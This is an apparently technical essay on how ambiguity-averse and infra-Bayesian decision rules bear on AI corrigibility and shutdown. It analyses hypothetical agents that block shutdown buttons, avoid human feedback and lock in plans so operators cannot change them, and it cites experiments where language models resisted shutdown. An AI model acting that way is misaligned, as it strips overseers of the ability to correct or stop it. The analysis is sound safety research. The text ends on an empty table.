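In the top row, the maxmin robot bypasses a human who is probably very reliable, because it can't rule out that the human is wrong 30% of the time. The example depends on the best guess being close to the bottom of the range, since a single-prior robot that used the midpoint, 0.15, would also bypass the human.

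An unfamiliar situation would probably widen both ranges. The robot would be less sure of its plan, but also less sure that the human understands what is going on. So the unfamiliarity could make a maxmin robot either more or less likely to defer.

The error model here is crude. It matches one in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), where the human is either rational or picks the worse option, and Benavoli and colleagues call that kind of irrational human unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs less often when more is at stake and allows the plan with probability

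$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how erratic the human is. With $\beta = 5$, the human makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and about 2% of the time when 20 are. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

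$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

$E[\pi'(U)]$ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's real value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if its uncertainty and the human's responsiveness are large enough to outweigh the loss from mistaken corrections. If $\sigma$ is close to 0, deferring brings only that loss.

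Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful to people when its uncertainty was accurate. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more plans to choose from. Someone who widened a credal set just to get more deference would presumably also make the robot less useful.

They also suggest looking for robot policies that are robust to a whole class of possible human behaviour. The top row of the table gives a small example, in which this robustness makes the robot bypass the human.

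### When the agent can't predict life without it

An agent that asks for help when it wants it, as Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor, may still resist an interruption it didn't ask for. Suppose the operators order a shutdown for routine reasons, so the agent learns nothing from the order about whether shutting down is a good idea. The agent puts the expected value of staying on between 1 and 2. It understands much less about what would happen without it, so it puts the expected value of being off between −4 and 8.

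A single-prior agent that used the midpoints would shut down, because shutting down scores 2 and staying on scores 1.5. A maxmin agent would stay on, because the worst case is 1 for staying on and −4 for shutting down. An agent that minimised its largest regret would shut down, because staying on could score up to 7 points less than shutting down, while shutting down could score at most 6 points less than staying on.

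The original game leaves this problem out by fixing the value of being off at 0. That is harmless for a single-prior agent, because subtracting the same uncertain quantity from every option doesn't change which has the highest average, but it can change which option maxmin picks. If the two values in the example vary independently, staying on is worth between 7 points less and 6 points more than being off. An agent that measured everything relative to being off would therefore compare −7 with 0 and shut down, so whether the agent obeys depends on the designer's choice of zero point.

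Whether a credal set makes an agent more deferential depends on what is ambiguous. Ambiguity about the agent's own plan makes deferring more attractive, while ambiguity about human judgement or about the world after shutdown makes it less attractive. Designers can reduce ambiguity about the world after shutdown. If the operators have a tested backup that narrows the value of being off to between 1.5 and 2.5, the maxmin agent shuts down too. But such a backup may be hardest to arrange for the agents that most need an off switch.

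### Why deference needs uncertainty

When the human makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of what the human wants will never defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove this in a more detailed version of the game. The human first tells the robot which action she prefers in each of several pairs, and the robot estimates her utilities from her answers. In their example, the robot assists an online shop, which can refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. The robot finds an action it thinks might improve on the human's choice, and either takes it, leaves things as they are, or lets the human decide.

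Suppose the robot is certain that the new action is worth 5 and the old one 3, and that the human would approve the new one 90% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8, less than the 5 from taking the new action directly, because from the robot's point of view the human can only add errors. If the robot is unsure which action is better, the human's choice also provides information, which may outweigh the errors. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but not sufficient.

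Certainty has the same effect on a robot's deference whether or not it is justified. A neural network that outputs one estimate of each utility, with no measure of doubt, makes the robot act as if it were certain. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution over the human's utilities sometimes did. They also show that if asking carries any penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational human. They advise people who want to stay in charge not to penalise a system for asking.

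The robots in these results have a single prior. Some critics object that an AI may not have enough information to assign precise probabilities and should use a set of probabilities instead. Benavoli and colleagues reply that the critics confuse how the AI learns with what it learns. A robot with one prior can learn that a person's preferences are incomplete, or even the lower expectations the person uses to judge options, so the robot needn't be imprecise itself.

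This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only a set can represent an indecisive human, but it doesn't help a robot whose prior leaves out how people really choose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey on this problem, in which a robot with a wrong prior about human values or rationality can keep resisting correction even though its designers built it to be uncertain. A credal set might include the right description of the human where a single prior misses it. But including more ways for the human to be wrong also stopped the maxmin robot from deferring. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could use what they know about people to choose priors that favour deference.

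### Options people can't compare

Companies often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and people usually have to pick one. Suppose one answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for kindness, and the other scores 4 and 8. Someone who cares about both qualities may have no settled way to weigh one against the other, and may choose the accurate answer today and the kind one tomorrow.

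Benavoli and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person who has to choose between options they can't compare looks like someone who makes random mistakes. A robot that is certain of its estimates will then avoid supervision, even though the person has made no mistakes. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the options, and having the robot learn a separate utility for each quality. If the person is rational, no other action is then better on every quality than deferring.

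Under this guarantee, as under Walley's maximality rule, deferring is permissible, but acting may be too. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a robot in this position takes no action, so a designer who wanted it to ask instead would have to add a rule for that. They do expect robots with several utilities to defer more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

### Putting shutdown first

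Benavoli and colleagues aim to make a robot obey a shutdown command without relying on uncertainty. They want the robot to shut down when the human says so, stay on otherwise, and keep its preferences about tasks separate from its preferences about shutdown. They prove that a fixed preference for being on or off can't meet these requirements, so the robot must value whichever state the human has asked for.

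One way to get a robot to obey a command is to give it a bonus for obeying. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10 points, a bonus of 15 is enough when disobeying lets the robot finish one more task, but not when it lets the robot finish two and gain 20. Since nobody knows how many tasks there will be, no finite bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the robot would score the same whether it did its task well or badly.

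They therefore recommend a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares options by whether they obey the command and considers the task only to break ties. A maxmin agent with this priority would shut down in the example above, even though being off might be worth −4, because it considers obedience before it compares consequences.

Strict priorities become awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Building the priority in by hand also looks safer than hoping a model will learn it. In the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most language models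 were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

A larger gap is that this model takes the command as given and leaves out the robot's influence over whether it comes. A robot that always obeys gets the full obedience score whether or not the command comes, so its preference between the two depends only on the task. If shutting down means doing less of the task, the robot has a reason to keep the human from giving the command. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how such incentives develop over time.

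### Why indifference to the button is fragile

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. In the first, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. The conditions include that the agent thinks one step ahead and wants a higher chance of whatever outcome it prefers. Designers usually want neither kind of agent. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, however, considers making shutdown an AI's main goal, though such a system might first release other powerful AI systems to make sure that it had succeeded.

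Thornley's second theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent to whether someone presses its shutdown button. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long run, and discover 0 to 5 facts in either. For a run of a given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If its preferences are transitive, it can compare any two options, and its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, then each short run can be exactly as good as at most one of the long runs. The agent is therefore indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it cares whether someone presses the button.

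The third theorem adds that a patient agent will make sacrifices to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent prefers discovering 5 facts today and 9 tomorrow to discovering 6 on each day, and prefers 6 on each day to discovering 6 today and then shutting down. By transitivity, it would give up a fact today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and discover 9 facts then, and a more patient agent would give up more.

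A maxmin agent meets all the conditions of the theorem about indifference, so having a credal set doesn't make it indifferent to the button.

An older proposal, which Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, tries to create the indifference artificially by adjusting the agent's utility so that being off is always worth as much as staying on. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains two of its problems. An agent that coordinates a fleet of drones would give up nothing to make sure they land safely after a shutdown, because the adjustment makes a bad shutdown worth as much to it as a good one. New information can also destroy the indifference. If staying on will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the designers can set the value of being off at 50. Once the agent learns the actual value of staying on, it has an incentive to press the shutdown button if that value is 0 and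 to keep the button from being pressed if it is 100.

Under maxmin, an agent that is indifferent between staying on and being shut down may still try to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose keeping a power grid agent on is worth 10 points if demand is high and 0 if it is low, while shutting it down is worth 0 if demand is high and 10 if it is low. The agent has no idea how likely high demand is. Both options have a worst case of 0, so it is indifferent between them. But if there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button, the agent's worst-case expected value is 1 point, and if the chance is 50%, it is 5 points, because the agent then expects 5 points whether demand is high or low. The agent would therefore give up as many as 4 points to raise the chance of a press from 10% to 50%. A single-prior agent that considered high and low demand equally likely would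 expect 5 points whatever the chance of a press, so it would leave the button alone.

### Ignoring when shutdown comes

Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, from start to shutdown. The agent ranks lives of the same length, for example by how much money it earns for its user in each, but has no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random.

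Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

Suppose a badly designed agent's goal is to make paperclips. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that it will run for one day and make 5 paperclips, and a 50% chance that it will run for two days and make 12. If it blocks the button, it will make one fewer paperclip in either case, but the chance of an early shutdown falls to 10%. An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because that raises its expected output from 8.5 paperclips to 10.3. A POST agent only compares runs of the same length. Blocking the button makes both the one-day and two-day runs worse, so the agent doesn't resist shutdown, even though its goals are still bad.

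Thornley argues that POST should be easier to instil than a general aversion to resisting shutdown. What counts as resistance depends on what people want. An agent can avoid shutdown by manipulating the user or by doing good work, and only the manipulation counts. An agent can learn POST from a simpler signal. The trainers reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and don't let it see or remember its earlier choices, so it learns to choose the length at random. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well for simple reinforcement learning agents. The result is encouraging, but it is far from being evidence about systems that understand what a shutdown is.

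Another objection to agents with incomplete preferences is that someone could lead them through a series of trades until they pay for something they could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

An agent with a credal set can also have incomplete preferences if it uses maximality instead of maxmin. If staying on is worth between 1 and 2 and being off is worth between −4 and 8, neither is better under every distribution, so the agent has no preference. But adding 10 points to the value of staying on makes it better under every distribution, so the agent then prefers it. POST requires a lack of preference that no improvement can remove, and ambiguity alone doesn't produce that.

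### Deference that fades

An agent that defers because it is uncertain what people want may stop deferring once it finds out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their off-switch game, where the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If it had another way to learn this, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

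Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the objection. Suppose an AI knows that one of two goals is right, but not which, and expects its operators to pursue the right one fairly well without it, for 6 points. A compromise between the goals would score only 4 points, so the AI prefers to let them switch it off. But if the operators' behaviour depends on which goal is right, the AI can find out by watching them. If it could then score 10 points by pursuing the right goal itself, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything, as long as it foresees that it will.

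Making the right goal impossible to discover doesn't help keep an AI deferential. The AI has reason to defer only if it thinks human behaviour reflects the right goal, and if that is true, it can learn about the goal by watching humans. When it can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it averages over the goals that remain possible and acts on the resulting utility function.

A maxmin agent has the same incentive, even though it doesn't average. If watching people reliably reveals the right goal, then watching them and pursuing that goal earns about 10 points whichever goal is right, so this plan beats shutdown under every distribution in the set. An agent whose set is too wide for it to learn from what it sees might keep deferring, because it would expect to be stuck with the compromise. But that same inability to learn would make it a poor assistant.

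A set may help more if the danger is that the agent will learn the wrong lesson. Arbital suggests looking for an AI that believes its own reasoning about its goal could be flawed in a way that more evidence won't fix. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is that it will confidently settle on the wrong goal and earn 0 points, while its operators would earn 6 without it. A single-prior agent accepts shutdown only if it gives this hypothesis a probability above 40%, because otherwise it expects more than 6 points from learning and acting. A maxmin agent accepts shutdown if any distribution in its set gives the hypothesis that much probability, even if its best guess is far lower.

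This is probably the best argument for expecting a credal set to support correction in the long run, but it depends on the designers leaving out the possibility that the operators are just as badly mistaken. If the set includes that possibility, shutdown has an equally bad worst case, and the agent has no reason to accept it. Lexical priority and POST avoid this problem because neither relies on the agent being uncertain about what people want, so learning more about people wouldn't weaken them.

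## Changing plans after new information

A maxmin agent can make a plan, learn something it expected to learn, and then reject the plan. Nate Soares's mystery coin gives a simple example. Its chance of heads, $\theta$, is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a winning 50-cent bet pays 110 cents. In this version, a bookmaker flips a second, fair coin and then offers the agent a single bet, that the mystery coin will land the same way.

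Suppose the agent has to answer before the fair coin lands. The bet on heads is worth $110\theta - 50$ cents and the bet on tails is worth $110(1-\theta) - 50$, so accepting whichever bet comes up is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(110\theta - 50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 110\theta) = 5.$$

The unknown $\theta$ cancels out, so accepting is worth exactly 5 cents under every distribution in the set, and the agent accepts. If the fair coin then lands heads, the bet on heads could be worth as little as −6 cents, so the agent now wants to refuse. If the coin lands tails, the agent wants to refuse the bet on tails for the same reason. The agent therefore prefers a plan that it can foresee rejecting later, which is called dynamic inconsistency.

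An agent with a single prior doesn't have this problem. If it were sure that $\theta$ was 0.4, it would plan to take the bet on tails and refuse the bet on heads, and it would still want to do so after the fair coin landed.

### Why the range widens

The agent's chance of winning is exactly 0.5 before the fair coin lands and between 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards, whichever way it lands. When an observation widens a probability interval whatever its outcome, the effect is called dilation.

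The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more extreme example from the philosopher Roger White. White picks a claim you know nothing about. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with the claim facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up. White argues that if you know you will end up with this interval either way, you should already have it before the toss.

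The best reply is that the two outcomes leave the agent with the same interval but different sets of distributions. In one set, heads goes with the claim being true, and in the other, with its being false. Similarly, with the mystery coin, if $\theta$ is 0.4, the bet on heads is bad and the bet on tails is good, and if $\theta$ is 0.6, the reverse holds. No value makes both bets bad. The agent's beliefs include this fact both before and after the fair coin lands, but once it has landed, the maxmin rule's verdict depends only on the worst case for the bet on offer.

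The agent therefore has a reason to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a single-prior agent's choices, essentially because the agent can ignore it. But a maxmin agent that looks ahead knows it will refuse the bet if it sees the fair coin first. Refusing leaves it with nothing, while deciding before it sees the coin is worth 5 cents, so it would pay up to 5 cents to keep the coin covered or for a device that forced it to accept the bet.

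An agent that doesn't look ahead can do worse. It accepts the bet, and after the fair coin lands, the bookmaker offers to cancel for a fee of 5 cents. Keeping the bet could be worth −6, so the agent pays the fee and loses 5 cents however the two coins land. Schervish and colleagues' proof that maxmin agents avoid sure losses doesn't cover this case, because it concerns bets that the agent favours at the same time.

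### Feedback an agent would rather not hear

Information becomes a problem for a maxmin agent when the agent gets it from a human and then makes the decision itself, rather than letting the human decide as in the off-switch game.

Suppose an agent has a plan with a 0.7 probability of being good. Carrying it out gains 10 points if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, for an expected gain of 4. A new user who knows whether the plan is good signals approval or disapproval by raising or lowering a hand, but the agent doesn't know which gesture means approval where this user comes from. After either gesture, the probability that the plan is good could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent judges the plan by its worst case, which is now −10, so it drops the plan. Before seeing the gesture, it would have given up almost 4 points to avoid looking at the user. A single-prior agent that was 90% sure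 a raised hand meant approval would act on a raised hand and stop at a lowered one. It would average 6 points, 2 more than without the gesture.

Partial ignorance is enough to cause the problem. Let $m$ be the chance that the agent reads the gesture correctly. Following the user's advice is then worth $10m - 3$, which is more than 4 only if $m$ is above 0.7. If the agent's range for $m$ runs from 0.8 to 1, following the advice is worth at least 5 points, so the agent prefers to look. If the range starts below 0.7, the agent's worst case is better if it doesn't look. Designers who want such an agent to seek advice should therefore first give it good evidence that the advice is reliable, or that it understands what people are telling it.

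The incentive for an AI agent to bind itself to its current plan may be harder to deal with. The agent could act before the feedback arrives, or pass the job to a simpler program that never reconsiders. Either method also stops the operators from changing the agent's plan. Predicting that it will abandon a plan it currently prefers is enough to give the agent this incentive, even if it has nothing against its operators.

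### The case against sets

The most widely discussed version of the objection comes from Adam Elga's 2010 paper, which argues that rational beliefs must be precise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of his example, a coin's chance of heads is completely unknown. You know that someone will offer you two bets, one after the other. The first loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. The second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so refusing both seems irrational. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with a set of probabilities could forbid refusing both. Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out a kind of rule that does, and Elga conceded the point in an erratum. Bradley and Steele reply that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both.

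A maxmin agent that looks ahead handles Elga's bets well. If it has taken the first bet, adding the second turns a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5, so it will take the second. Taking the first bet therefore leads to 5 rather than the 0 it would get by refusing. The two-coin example is harder because the agent never holds both bets at once.

Teddy Seidenfeld criticizes maxmin more directly. He argues that agents that give up the independence axiom run into problems when they make choices in sequence, and that it is better to give up the complete ranking, as Levi's rule does. But Peter Hammond had used an example very like Elga's when discussing Levi's rule, so changing the rule doesn't obviously end the dispute.

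Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that anyone who calls Ellsberg's choices rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call irrational, such as avoiding free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. The two-coin agent avoids free information, and sunk costs affect decisions under some of the remedies below.

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, note that philosophers dispute how much it matters whether a series of decisions could guarantee that an agent loses money, and that avoiding such losses doesn't show that an agent does well in practice. In their simulations, a player sees four tosses of a coin, then bets on the next toss or abstains, and repeats this 1,000 times with the same coin. Stan, a single-prior player who starts by treating every bias as equally likely, has done at least as well as every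 other player tested, and better than players with credal sets. This is evidence that using sets can hurt performance when the situation is simple. But every toss in a test came from one coin with a fixed bias, as Stan assumed, so the results are little evidence of how Stan would do if someone swapped the coin.

### Who moves first

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain the inconsistency by imagining a hostile bookie who picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. The agent's best strategy depends on when the bookie picks.

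If the bookie has to choose $\theta$ before the fair coin lands, accepting earns the agent 5 cents whatever the bookie chooses. The agent should plan to accept, and it should still accept after seeing the fair coin, because the bookie can no longer change $\theta$. If the bookie chooses $\theta$ after seeing the fair coin, it will pick 0.4 against a bet on heads and 0.6 against a bet on tails. Accepting then loses 6 cents on average, so the agent should plan to refuse. Both strategies are consistent, but the maxmin agent is not, because it plans as if it were playing the first game and then acts as if it were playing the second.

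An engineer can often tell which game is closer to reality. The mystery coin's bias was fixed when somebody made it, so the first game fits. A security agent facing attackers who watch its alerts and adapt is closer to the second game. Most environments contain no bookie, but Grünwald and Halpern use the bookie to work out what kind of worst case an agent is guarding against.

The maxmin agent in the two-coin example updates in the standard way, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. This method also discards evidence about which distribution is right. An example adapted from Grünwald and Halpern, with a story and numbers added, concerns a machine with a warning light. Under one theory, the light is off 99% of the time, and the machine works 99% of the time when the light is off and 1% of the time when it is on. The other theory is the same, but with "on" and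 "off" swapped. Under both theories, the machine works about 98% of the time.

Now the agent sees that the light is off. That is 99 times more likely under the first theory, so the machine probably works. But separate updating ignores how badly the second theory predicted the light. It gives the machine a 99% chance of working under the first theory and a 1% chance under the second. The agent's best worst-case strategy for guessing whether the machine works is now to toss a coin, even though its guess was right 98% of the time before it looked at the light.

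The Alpha Cut rule fixes this problem by dropping any distribution that gave the observation a much lower probability than the one that predicted it best. Here it would drop the second theory. It doesn't help with the two coins, where it drops nothing because every value of $\theta$ gives the fair coin the same chance of landing heads. Peden and colleagues conclude that Alpha Cut has coherence problems of its own and that some alternatives are more promising.

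### Refusing from the start

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, restore consistency by enlarging the set so that it is rectangular. We can build a distribution by taking the probabilities of the next observation from any member of the set and then, for each possible observation, taking the probabilities of what follows from any member, not necessarily the same one. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution built this way.

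The two-coin set isn't rectangular, because the mystery coin has the same bias whichever way the fair coin lands. The smallest rectangular set that contains it allows one bias, $\theta_H$, if the fair coin lands heads and another, $\theta_T$, if it lands tails. Accepting is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(110\,\theta_H - 50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 110\,\theta_T),$$

which is −6 when $\theta_H = 0.4$ and $\theta_T = 0.6$. The agent refuses before the fair coin lands and refuses afterwards. It has no reason to cover the coin or bind itself, and nobody can sell it a cancellation.

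Epstein and Schneider prove that this is the only way to get consistency if the agent follows the maxmin axioms at every stage. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. (Their theorem assumes that every distribution gives every possible observation some probability.)

Using the rectangular set can cost the agent more than 5 cents, because that set lets the bias change before each toss even though there is only one mystery coin. Suppose the agent can commit to ten bets on heads and ten on tails, on twenty separate tosses, and it sees each result before the next toss. Under every distribution in the original set, the package has an expected value of one dollar. Under the rectangular set, the worst case is an expected loss of 6 cents on every bet, or 120 cents in all.

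In Ellsberg's urn, rectangularity can even reverse the usual preference for betting on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Epstein and Schneider suppose that the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls, and that someone will first announce whether the ball is one particular colour, here yellow. With the original set, "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 and "red or yellow" has a probability of at least 1/2, so the agent prefers "black or yellow". But if it learns that the ball isn't yellow, red has a probability of at least 0.4 and black of at least 1/3, so it prefers "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so the agent can foresee that it will never end up preferring "black or yellow".

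With the rectangular set, the lowest probability is 1/2 for "red or yellow" and about 0.44 for "black or yellow", so the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start. The agent is now consistent, but the enlarged set has made the known 2/3 probability of "black or yellow" ambiguous. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that this looks wrong and conclude that consistency is problematic in some settings with ambiguity.

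Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent sees the mystery coin land first and the fair coin second, the original two-coin set is already rectangular. The agent knows that it will have an even chance of winning however the mystery coin lands, so it accepts and earns its 5 cents. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the term "rectangularity" can mislead because it leaves out this dependence. A designer who enlarges a set to make it rectangular therefore needs to know what the agent will observe and when, which is difficult in an unfamiliar situation.

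Rectangular sets make more sense when beliefs are naturally specified one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that goes up or down by 1 each period, where the chance of a rise lies within some range and can change between periods, so a new worst case at every step is possible. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds a similar structure into statistics. It fixes the probabilities of the data and specifies a separate set of beliefs for each result, and an imaginary opponent chooses from that set after the data arrive. If each set here is the range from 0.4 to 0.6, an agent using this approach also values accepting at −6 cents and refuses.

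### Planning around a refusal, or sticking to the plan

An agent could instead keep its original set of probabilities and accept that its preferences will change. Epstein and Schneider point out that a theory of such an agent must also specify how it resolves conflicts between its earlier and later preferences.

Marciano Siniscalchi proposes consistent planning, in which the agent predicts what it will want at each later stage and chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. If it can decide only after seeing the fair coin, it predicts that it will refuse and expects to earn nothing. It avoids the cancellation trick by turning down the original bet, because it foresees paying the fee. But it will pay up to 5 cents if someone offers to keep the coin covered or to lock in its acceptance. The agent is still as cautious as before once it has learned something. For an AI that should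 welcome feedback, though, consistent planning looks like the wrong remedy, because the agent will seek ways to avoid information and lock in its decisions.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose an agent that picks the best plan in advance and then updates its set of probabilities so that the plan stays optimal. In the two-coin example, the agent plans to accept the bet. If the fair coin lands heads, it might keep only values of $\theta$ of at least 5/11, or about 0.455, at which the bet on heads doesn't lose money on average. If the fair coin lands tails, it might keep only values up to 6/11. The agent accepts in both cases, so it has no reason to pay for a commitment.

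The fair coin gave no evidence about the mystery coin, but the agent dropped the low values of $\theta$ because they conflicted with its plan. If it had started with different options, it might have made a different plan and drawn different conclusions from the same toss. So an operator couldn't read its updated set as a summary of the evidence.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesian agents also stick to their plans, but they record the reason separately instead of changing the probabilities. In place of each distribution in the set, the agent stores a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is a constant. This pair assigns a payoff $f$ the value

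$$\lambda\,E_\mu[f] + b,$$

and the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across all the pairs is highest. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is 0.

When the agent makes an observation, it updates each pair as follows. Let $L$ be 1 in the branches of the future that are consistent with the observation and 0 in the rest. Let $g$ be the payoff that the agent's policy would have earned in the branches that are now ruled out. As Aryal and colleagues write it, the first step of the update is

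$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\,E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The first part of the new pair is the probability in the branches that remain possible, not yet scaled back up to 1. The second part is the old constant plus what the agent expected to earn in the other branches.

Suppose the two-coin agent's policy is to accept either bet, and the fair coin lands heads. We need to follow only the two extreme values of $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.4, the bet on tails would have been worth 16 cents, and the fair coin had a 1/2 chance of landing tails, so we add 8 cents to the constant. If $\theta$ is 0.6, the bet on tails would have been worth −6 cents, so we add −3 cents. The bet on heads also counts for half its value, because the fair coin had only a 1/2 chance of landing heads.

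| | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant from the tails branch | 8 | −3 | |
| Half the value of the bet on heads | −3 | 8 | |
| Accept: the sum of the two | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse: the constant alone | 8 | −3 | −3 |

So the agent still accepts. The value of $\theta$ that makes the bet on heads bad would also have made the bet on tails good, and the constants preserve that connection.

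The second step rescales the result. The theory measures payoffs from 0 to 1, which keeps the constants from being negative. The agent subtracts the same amount from every constant and multiplies everything by the same factor, so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has a value of 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has a value of 1. If losing the bet is 0 and winning it is 1, refusing has a payoff of 5/11. The agent now has one pair with a 0.4 chance of heads and a constant of 0.2, and another with a 0.6 chance of heads and a constant of 0. Accepting is worth 0.6 under both. Refusing is worth about 0.65 under the first and 0.45 under the second, so accepting still has the better worst case.

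If the set contains only one distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every action and can't affect the choice. The update then gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

The scale factors matter in the warning light example. After the agent sees that the light is off, the first theory has a weight of 0.99 and the second only 0.01, so the second theory can count only slightly against a guess that the machine works. With the constants included, that guess is still right about 98% of the time under both theories.

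In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy use another example to explain why they needed the constants. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 point for matching the coin. In the other, it earns half a point whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" guarantees an average of at least 0.5 points, while always matching the coin guarantees only 0.25.

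Once the coin has landed heads, either answer could earn 0 or 1, so an agent that updated in the ordinary way would have no reason to prefer one. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts what saying "tails" after tails would have contributed, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these constants included, saying "tails" now has a worst case of 0.5 and saying "heads" has one of 0.25, as in the original plan. Gilboa and Schmeidler had described an equivalent update in 1993. Appel and Kosoy's main contribution was to combine it with reinforcement learning.

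### What might have happened

An infra-Bayesian agent's choice can depend on things that didn't happen and can no longer affect it. Suppose the bookmaker had planned to offer no bet if the fair coin landed tails. Both constants would then be 0, and accepting the bet on heads would have a worst case of −3 instead of 5, so the agent would refuse. Two agents with the same evidence about the mystery coin could therefore be offered the same bet, and one could accept and the other refuse because they had different beliefs about what the bookmaker would have done on tails. This resembles letting sunk costs affect a decision, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain.

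The choice also depends on what the agent would have done. If its policy was to refuse the bet on tails, the constants are again 0, and it will refuse the bet on heads too. Accepting both bets and refusing both are each stable policies, meaning the agent sees no reason to change its response to one bet while its response to the other stays the same. The update keeps the agent from abandoning the better policy if it already has it, but to find that policy, the agent has to compare complete policies from the start.

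Counting the other branch is easier to defend if somebody ends up in it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each facing its own toss of the fair coin and its own toss of the same mystery coin. About half will be offered the bet on heads and half the bet on tails. If they all accept, they can expect to earn 50 dollars in total, whatever the mystery coin's bias. If each one declines to guard against its own worst case, they earn nothing. For a single agent making one irreversible decision, the other branch is only hypothetical, so the argument for counting it has to rest on the value of sticking to a good plan.

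Sticking to the plan can also remove the caution that made the set attractive. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, if the set is convex, the best plan made in advance is also the best plan for some single distribution in the set. In the two-coin example, a single-prior agent that put $\theta$ at 0.5 would also accept both bets. The distribution depends on the decision problem, so one prior could not necessarily replace the set everywhere. But the infra-Bayesian agent shows no sign of ambiguity aversion when it takes the bet on heads.

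The same differences appear in how the agents respond to the user's gesture when they don't know what it means.

| Agent | Two-coin bet | Would pay to avoid information or bind itself? | The user's gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
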